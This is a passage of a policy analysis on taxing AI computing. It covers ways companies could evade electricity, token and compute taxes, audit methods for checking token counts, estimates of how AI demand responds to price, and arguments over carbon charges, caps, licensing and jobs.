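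Norway had the same problem with oil. Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains that oil companies often sell to their own affiliates, so the authorities set *norm prices* and use these instead of the actual sale prices to calculate taxable income. A company pays no tax on what it earns above the norm price and cannot deduct the shortfall if it sells below it, according to Industriminne Gullfaks' *Gullfaks reference price*. Selling cheaply to an affiliate therefore doesn't save tax. A government could similarly set a norm rent for each type of chip. The minimum in Wyden's proposal serves a similar purpose, but it is calculated from the site's costs.

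Operators can avoid a tax that the state collects only through electricity bills by generating power on site. A site drawing 150 megawatts would save $87 million a year in tax at 6.6 cents per kWh, although it would have to buy turbines and gas. If the turbines emitted 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh and the grid 345, the switch would add about 390,000 tonnes a year, causing $74 million of damage at $190 a tonne. Kazakhstan's lower rate for self-generated power encourages this switch. In Virginia, which taxes self-generated power at the full rate, officials could check operators' readings against the gas supplier's records.

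### Relabelling and splitting

A tax on AI alone would give companies a reason to report their AI work as something else. If a 150-megawatt site with shared power and cooling reported that AI used 60% of its electricity when it actually used 80%, it would save about $17 million a year at the carbon charge. Separate meters on the racks that hold accelerators would make this harder, but accelerators also run scientific simulations and graphics. Taxing all computing would remove the incentive to misreport, but it would also charge companies that use no AI.

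Token taxes could also be avoided. Under Irwin and colleagues' exemption for business sales, a customer could pose as a business, or a firm could buy tokens for resale and bundle them into an untaxed subscription. Ordinary sales taxes have the same problem and address it by requiring the buyer to register and the final seller to pay the tax.

Thresholds encourage companies to split their sites or sales to stay below them. Under Public Citizen's suggested minimum of 20 megawatts, a company planning a 30-megawatt site could build two 15-megawatt sites instead and save $2.9 million a year, even at Virginia's low rate. With Virginia's one-megawatt threshold, the company would need more than 30 sites, each saving less than $100,000 a year, which would hardly pay for the extra buildings and grid connections. A law can also treat neighbouring sites with the same owner as one. The revenue threshold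 in a token tax would have to apply to the combined sales of the whole corporate group.

### Miscounting tokens

A token tax would rely on counts from the company that owes it. A provider could report too few tokens, leave out the reasoning tokens that users never see, or claim to run a model with a lower tax rate. It would have a strong reason to do so, because a 10% tax on $10 billion of sales is $1 billion. The carbon charge on the same sales would be about $50 million to $130 million, using Couch's and Wickham's energy estimates.

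Irwin and colleagues propose three audits, with each one used only if the one before it fails:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported count with its own records, without seeing inside the model. It already records how much computing each customer uses, and the law would make it record tokens too.
2. If that does not settle the count, the provider pays a *norm rate* based on the average number of tokens such a model uses per request.
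3. As a last resort, the provider opens its systems to outside auditors.

They call the first two stages unsolved, so for now a tax office would have to start with the last. The first stage is also no longer independent when the same company runs the cloud and provides the AI, as Google does with Gemini. Irwin and colleagues would give the combined company the same duties, so it would be checking itself.

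Researchers have made the most progress on identifying which model a service is running. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that sends a service 200 requests and examines only the text of the replies, for less than 16 cents in fees. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. The test is accurate enough for choosing whom to inspect, but not for issuing tax bills. Unofficial resellers need checking. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a finding that about 45.8% of their services failed such checks, including one sold as GPT-5 that resembled a small Chinese model.

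These tests need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra and compares a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service. It can expose a dishonest reseller, but it cannot check the official service.

Counting tokens is harder because the same text can be split in several ways. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) give the example of "Tangier, Morocco", which a model might write as four tokens and a dishonest provider might bill as seven. Their auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each reply, compares this with the reported count and adds up the evidence across replies. It caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies while keeping false accusations below 5%. However, it needs the model's internal probabilities,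 and only the provider can grant access to these for a closed model.

The test is designed to protect customers, so it looks for inflated counts. An auditor could reverse it to look for understated ones, but splitting text differently is probably a poor way to evade tax. Models already tend to write common words as single tokens, so a provider could raise the count much more than it could lower it. Leaving whole requests or hidden reasoning out of the count would save far more tax.

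Existing audits of hidden reasoning are weak. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked an audit in which the provider submits its hidden text in blocks and an auditor checks whether samples look relevant to the answer. By submitting copies of the same blocks, a dishonest provider could inflate the token count by 1,469% on average, turning a $100 bill into about $1,569. Evading a tax would be even easier, because checking the submitted blocks cannot reveal any that the provider left out. Hoque and colleagues conclude that any audit relying on evidence from the audited company has this weakness.

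Customers hold better evidence for paid use. Hoque and colleagues note that OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens, although Irwin and colleagues treat them as not billed directly to users. A provider that hid these tokens from the tax office would need two sets of figures, and its business customers would have the true one. Tax offices already compare buyers' and sellers' invoices to enforce VAT. Comparing records does not work for free services or flat monthly subscriptions, where customers don't receive a token count.

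Newer systems make such records harder to forge. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the customer's software, any intermediary and the provider each sign a record of every request, so a request missing from the bill can be detected if one of them submits its copy. Servers using the system ran at 94% to 107% of their normal speed, and each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of extra processing. The system assumes that the customer is honest and keeps the records. This is safe when the risk is overcharging, but a customer who shares in a tax saving has a reason to discard them.

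*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that doesn't rely on customers. An auditor poses as a customer, sends random requests and then demands a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the stated model and counted correctly. Even if each check had only a 1% chance of exposing a false reply, about 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests. The checks reduced the servers' output by about 1% or less.

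A tax office could use the same approach to find missing requests. Suppose the provider had to file a sealed list of all its requests each month. If it left out a random tenth of them, 29 test purchases would have about a 95% chance of exposing it, because the chance that all 29 appeared on the list is about 5% (0.9^29). A provider could still leave out one large customer that no inspector could imitate, so the office would also need to compare that customer's invoices with the list.

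The norm rate remains the weakest stage. Norway's norm replaces the price of oil, but the tax still depends on how much the company sold. Irwin and colleagues would instead replace the quantity with a norm. Suppose the norm for a model is 5,000 tokens per request and applies to any provider that reports an average below 4,000. A provider of short chats that honestly reports an average of 800 would pay for more than six times its real use. A provider of coding agents that averages 50,000 could report 4,100, avoid the norm and pay for 8% of its use.

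Norway's procedure is still worth copying. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Petroleum Price Board and the norm prices* explains that the board sets prices after each quarter ends, using information from the companies, which can appeal. For the first quarter of 2026, it issued preliminary figures in May and final ones on 11 June, according to the Petroleum Price Board's *Norm price for crude oil produced on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2026). A norm set afterwards from actual data cannot go out of date the way a fixed rate per token does, but companies would not know their exact tax when they set their prices.

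### Which routes defeat which taxes

The table assumes that the electricity, emissions and water taxes cover all computing at large sites, including sites that generate their own power. It also assumes that the token tax applies in the customer's country, and that the other taxes apply where the computers are and cover only AI. "Yes" means the route avoids most of the tax, and "partly" means it works only for some companies or auditors could often catch it.

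| Tax base | Moving the computing | Running open models in house | Owning instead of renting | Generating power on site | Relabelling AI work | Splitting sites or firms | False counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, for on-site power |
| Emissions | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, for on-site power |
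| Water | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | No | No | No | Partly | Partly, for private wells |
| Operators' receipts | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Compute spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Calculations | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tokens | No | Yes | No, if the company still sells tokens | No | Partly | Partly | Partly for billed use, yes for free use |

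## Whether the charge would steer the use of compute

If a government closed off the main ways to avoid the carbon charge and collected the full 6.6 cents per kWh, people might use less AI, providers might run it more efficiently or on cleaner power, and officials might learn more about who runs how much compute. How far use would fall depends on how strongly buyers respond to price.

### Estimates of demand for AI

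The *price elasticity* of demand is the percentage fall in purchases divided by the percentage price rise that caused it. If a 10% price rise reduces use by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated price elasticities from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among AI models and the companies that run them. Comparing all the models gave 0.55, but better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides part of the response to price. Comparing companies that sold the same open model on the same day gave 1.11. That is probably too high for a tax, because a customer can avoid one company's price rise by switching to another, whereas a tax raises every company's price. The researchers expect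 a much smaller response across the whole market in the short run, though perhaps a larger one over several years, because firms take time to decide how much AI to use.

Other estimates of the price elasticity range from about 0.06 to 1.2. Lisk (2026) found 0.78 to 1.10 for groups of models on OpenRouter, depending on how large a potential market the calculation assumed. *State of AI* (2026) compares models' prices with their use and finds that a 10% lower price goes with 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. That figure is probably too low, because it doesn't correct for the models' quality. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, collect estimates for rented cloud computers: 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, and between 0.5 and 0.94 in two recent studies. An energy model, *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), assumes 0.2 to 0.7, on the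 grounds that computing is a small part of what an AI service is worth to its users.

A sale in summer 2026 seems to point to much stronger responses to price. OpenAI cut the price of two new models, Terra and Luna, by about 60% and 90% for most of a 19-day period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, which would imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. It also reports that roughly three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. But use of rivals' models rose slightly during the sale, so these figures don't show how much of the extra use was new and how much was growth that the rivals would otherwise have had. The sale also lowered the prices of only two models, whereas a tax would raise the prices of all of them.

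The long-run record is just as hard to interpret. In June Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of *Jevons paradox*, named after the Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. But the two figures cover different periods, and models improved so much over that time that people would have used more of them even at a constant price.

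### How much less AI people would use

The carbon charge would raise the rental price of an older chip such as the H100 by about 4.4%. The table multiplies that rise by four of the elasticities. It also shows how quickly growth would make up the resulting loss if computing capacity doubled every seven months, the rate that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives for the largest single site.

| Elasticity | Source | Fall in use | Growth that makes up for it |
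|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | *State of AI* | 0.3% | 1 day |
| 0.2 | Lowest value in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | 0.9% | 3 days |
| 0.5 | A recent cloud study cited by Hull and Sattath | 2.2% | 7 days |
| 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues | 4.9% | 15 days |

The record capacity of a single site probably grows faster than total capacity. If total capacity took a year to double, growth would make up for the largest of these losses in 26 days. Customers who buy tokens would respond even less, because the charge comes to 0.5 to 1.3 cents per dollar they spend. At an elasticity of 1.11, they would buy about 0.6% to 1.4% fewer tokens.

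Customers respond to large bills. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that companies such as Uber and Amazon have limited their staff's AI use. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models, which usually need less energy. But OpenAI permanently cut Luna's list price by 80%, and a 1% charge would be hard to notice next to changes of that size.

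Evidence from electricity markets also suggests that operators would keep running despite the charge. According to *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, aluminium smelters shut down when power costs $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour, and steel mills cut output at $80 to $120. The carbon charge is $66 per megawatt-hour, so it could close a smelter by itself. Royal, in *The Compute Heat Rate*, estimates that AI work remains worth running until electricity costs about $3,270. Rental prices give figures of the same order, with an H100 earning about $1,500 for each megawatt-hour it uses and the newest chips about $2,750. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, expects operators to switch off lower-value AI work only at prices closer to $10,000, according to New Project Media's *Hans Royal’s Compute Heat Rate illustrates what a megawatt is worth*. Billimoria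 and Byers (2026), in *Bits-to-Watts*, found that the value varies widely by region, time and reliability of service, so some work would stop at much lower prices than an average suggests.

To halve AI use, a government would need a tax far larger than the carbon charge. At an elasticity of 1.11, the price of computing would have to rise by 87%, about 20 times the charge. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to quadruple, an increase about 70 times the charge. A corrective tax is meant only to stop use that is worth less than its full cost.

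### More efficient and cleaner computing

The charge would matter more to the companies that choose the chips, cooling and power supply. theCUBE Research reports that in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, energy at 8.34 cents per kWh makes up $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost, or 7%. A charge of 6.6 cents per kWh would raise the total cost by 5.6% and the price of electricity by 79%. An improvement that now saves $1 million of electricity would then save $1.79 million.

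Cheaper computing could cancel such savings by encouraging more use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox, but that depends on which costs fall. If a provider halves the electricity used per token and nothing else changes, its total cost falls by 3.5%. At an elasticity of 1.11, use then rises by 4% and electricity use still falls by 48%. If a new chip halves every cost, including its own, use more than doubles and electricity use rises by 8%. Hull and Sattath reach a similar result for subsidised computing: when electricity is a smaller share of the cost, demand must be more elastic for total energy use to rise. The Jevons paradox is therefore a weak objection to a charge that rewards saving electricity.

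It is less clear how many improvements companies would make because of the charge. Google cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold in a year without such a charge. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that energy bills alone are too weak an incentive, and point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built efficient models while American export rules limited its access to chips. This is evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency, but a chip shortage is a much stronger pressure than a 5.6% rise in costs.

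A carbon charge would have its strongest effect on where companies get their power. Choosing a grid that emits 50 grams per kWh over one that emits 800 would save about 14 cents per kWh. Over five years of constant use, the savings would be about $12,400 for each of the newest chips, or about three months of the chip's rent. A company would therefore choose the cleaner grid if doing so delayed its opening by less than about three months.

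Energy and carbon charges on other industries have mostly changed how companies produce, not how much. *The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared British factories that paid an energy tax in full with others that paid a fifth of the rate. Those that paid in full made larger cuts in electricity use and in energy per unit of output, and the study found no significant effect on jobs, revenue or closures. *The Joint Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading System on Carbon Emissions and Economic Performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans) found that the European carbon market cut regulated companies' emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without harming their economic performance. These results give reason to hope that a charge would make AI cleaner, but they are little guide to its effect on total emissions, because AI use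 is growing much faster than factory output was in those years.

### Better information

A tax also produces records, even at a very low rate, and a tax office can enforce filing, which was the weak point of Europe's reporting scheme for data centres.

The tax base would determine what officials learn. An electricity tax would show which companies run large sites and how much power each site uses, but not whether a site was training a model, answering prompts or processing video, or for which customers. A tax on rented compute hours would identify the customers, and a tax on tokens would show how much each provider's models produce. Electricity follows emissions most closely of the three, but taxing it would reveal the least about who is using AI and for what.

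Token records can be very informative. Michigan Public describes a working paper by the economists Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu, who used data on 380 trillion tokens to study AI's growth. A law would have to let the tax office share such records with researchers or with the officials who oversee AI. A government that wanted only the information could require reports, with real penalties, without imposing a tax.

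### Energy and the other risks of AI

Governments regulate compute for reasons besides the climate. They worry that people will use AI for cyberattacks or to design weapons, and that developers will lose control of very capable models. Energy use is a poor guide to these dangers. An attacker who ran 100 agentic sessions against a hospital's network, each using 0.6 kWh, would owe about $4 at the carbon charge, while a shop whose chatbot answered a million customer questions would owe about $16.

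Energy is a better guide to the scale of training, which is why lawmakers have used compute thresholds there. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But a charge would hardly affect a training run of that size. At 0.52 trillionths of a joule per calculation, its arithmetic would take about 1.4 million kWh, and the charge would be about $95,000. Even if memory, cooling and idle time raised the energy tenfold, the developer would owe less than $1 million. Training the same model on a cleaner grid or more efficient chips would reduce the charge without making the model any safer.

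| Tool | What the government sets | Effect on a dangerous use that needs little energy | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon or energy charge | A price per tonne or kWh | Almost none | Slightly less use, cleaner power |
| Licence | Who may train, release or run a model | Can prevent it, if tests reveal the danger | None, unless the licence has environmental conditions |
| Reporting threshold | The size above which companies must report | None below the threshold | None directly |
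| Cap | The total compute or energy allowed | None, unless the use is squeezed out by scarcity | Limits them, if the cap holds |

A licence can depend on what a model can do, because officials can require tests before they grant it. They can also refuse a licence, whereas a company that expects to earn billions from a risky model would pay a charge and go ahead. Bad judgement by officials does more harm under licensing than under a charge, since they can delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

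### Fixing a price or a quantity

A charge sets the price of emissions and lets companies decide how much to emit. A cap sets the total quantity, and companies trade permits at a price set by supply and demand. Officials could get the same result either way if they knew exactly how companies would respond, but they don't. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, explains how to choose under that uncertainty. A price is usually safer if each extra unit of emissions does about the same harm, because missing the intended quantity by a little then does little additional damage. A limit on quantity is safer if harm rises steeply beyond some point.

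A price suits carbon dioxide better than a cap, because one industry's emissions in one year barely change the damage from the next tonne. Suppose a government expected AI companies to want 100 terawatt-hours of electricity and capped their use at 95, but they turned out to want 150. If companies could save electricity only by computing less, the price of computing would have to rise until use fell by more than a third. For an H100 renting at $1.60 an hour, permits would cost about 77 cents per kWh if the price elasticity of demand for computing were 1.11, and $2.23 if it were 0.5, which is 12 to 34 times the climate damage from each kWh.

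The case for a limit applies to water use on the hottest day of the year, because a town's supply can run out. It might also apply to training compute if models became dangerous above some known scale, because a developer could then do great harm with one run, however high a charge it had paid.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal of January 2026 would apply tradable permits to AI. Each year a government would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use in inference, leaving training out. Companies could sell allowances, buy more or save them for later, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding their total. The allocation formula is:

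allowances = calculations performed × benchmark energy per calculation × assistance factor

The benchmark might be the energy that the most efficient tenth of companies use. The assistance factor is normally 1, and officials could raise it for a company that uses hydropower or lower it for one that burns fossil fuels. Bornstein and Bedi object that the IMF's electricity tax would penalise sites on clean power and push companies abroad. Their free allowances would reduce the pressure to move abroad, but only the assistance factor would address the penalty on clean power, and officials would have to set it for each company.

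The paper offers a proof that companies would perform fewer calculations if they could sell the ones they don't use. In its model, each calculation has a constant cost, *a*, and each additional one improves an AI service less than the last. A company then chooses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) calculations, where *k* describes how fast the improvements shrink. If it can sell an unused calculation for a price *b*, each one it performs costs *a* + *b*, because it gives up the sale. With *k* = 1 and *a* and *b* both at 0.01, it performs 7.1 units instead of 10.

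This proof assumes that a company's allowance is fixed, but under the formula it grows with the number of calculations. A company that uses 80% of the benchmark energy earns enough allowances for 1.25 calculations with each one it performs, and can sell the surplus. Its cost per calculation falls from 0.01 to 0.0075, so it performs 11.5 units, more than it would without the scheme. A company that uses 25% more energy than the benchmark performs 9.1 units. Basing allowances on past output, as the EU does, would delay this effect but not remove it. The scheme would usefully reward companies for using less energy per calculation, but it would not cap AI's total energy use. A cap would need a fixed total number of allowances, which officials could auction.

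### Jobs, revenue and growth

Most of the public argument about compute taxes concerns aims other than reducing environmental damage. *What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026), from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, notes that the Wall Street Journal quoted the economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, in a May article on the idea. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes Johnson as calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation." Slower automation would give workers time to retrain and governments time to adapt. This is a serious argument, but slowing automation noticeably would take a much higher rate than the climate damage justifies, because growth would make up for the effect of a climate-based charge in two weeks.

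Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow AI down and those who want to replace taxes on wages. It tells the first group that computing is not a vice like smoking, because AI also speeds up medical research, translation and engineering. It cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare a tax on AI computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". This objection is strong against a tax on every calculation or token but much weaker against a carbon charge, which would resemble charging steelworks for their smoke. The Reason Foundation itself describes how a carbon tax leads manufacturers to switch to cleaner energy.

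ITIF argues that higher costs would discourage companies, especially small ones, from adopting AI when official forecasts put American productivity growth at only 1.4% a year until 2035. The effect would depend on the rate. A firm that spends $10,000 a month on tokens would pay $50 to $130 more a month under the carbon charge and $1,000 more under a 10% token tax. The carbon charge is unlikely to change many decisions about adopting AI, but the token tax might. ITIF's warning that investment would move abroad applies to both, but also depends on the rate.

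Michel's main economic objection is that businesses use AI to make other things. If a software company pays a tax on computing, an insurer that buys the software pays part of it, and so does the insurer's customer. Products with more stages of production therefore carry more tax. This is a good reason to raise revenue from final sales instead, as Irwin and colleagues propose, but a corrective charge is meant to be passed along in this way.

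The dispute over revenue has no bearing on the carbon charge. Michel calculates that even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the federal deficit. ITIF estimates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. In response to the claim that a token tax would hold back useful growth, Irwin and colleagues suggest starting it only once AI is transforming the economy and companies' profits pass a threshold. That delay makes sense for a tax meant to share AI's gains, but not for a carbon charge, because emissions cause damage from the first kWh.

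Compliance costs are a better objection to some environmental charges. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that European companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, not counting certification. That sum might matter to a start-up, though hardly to a large provider. A charge on each request would require far more compliance work than a charge on a site's electricity.
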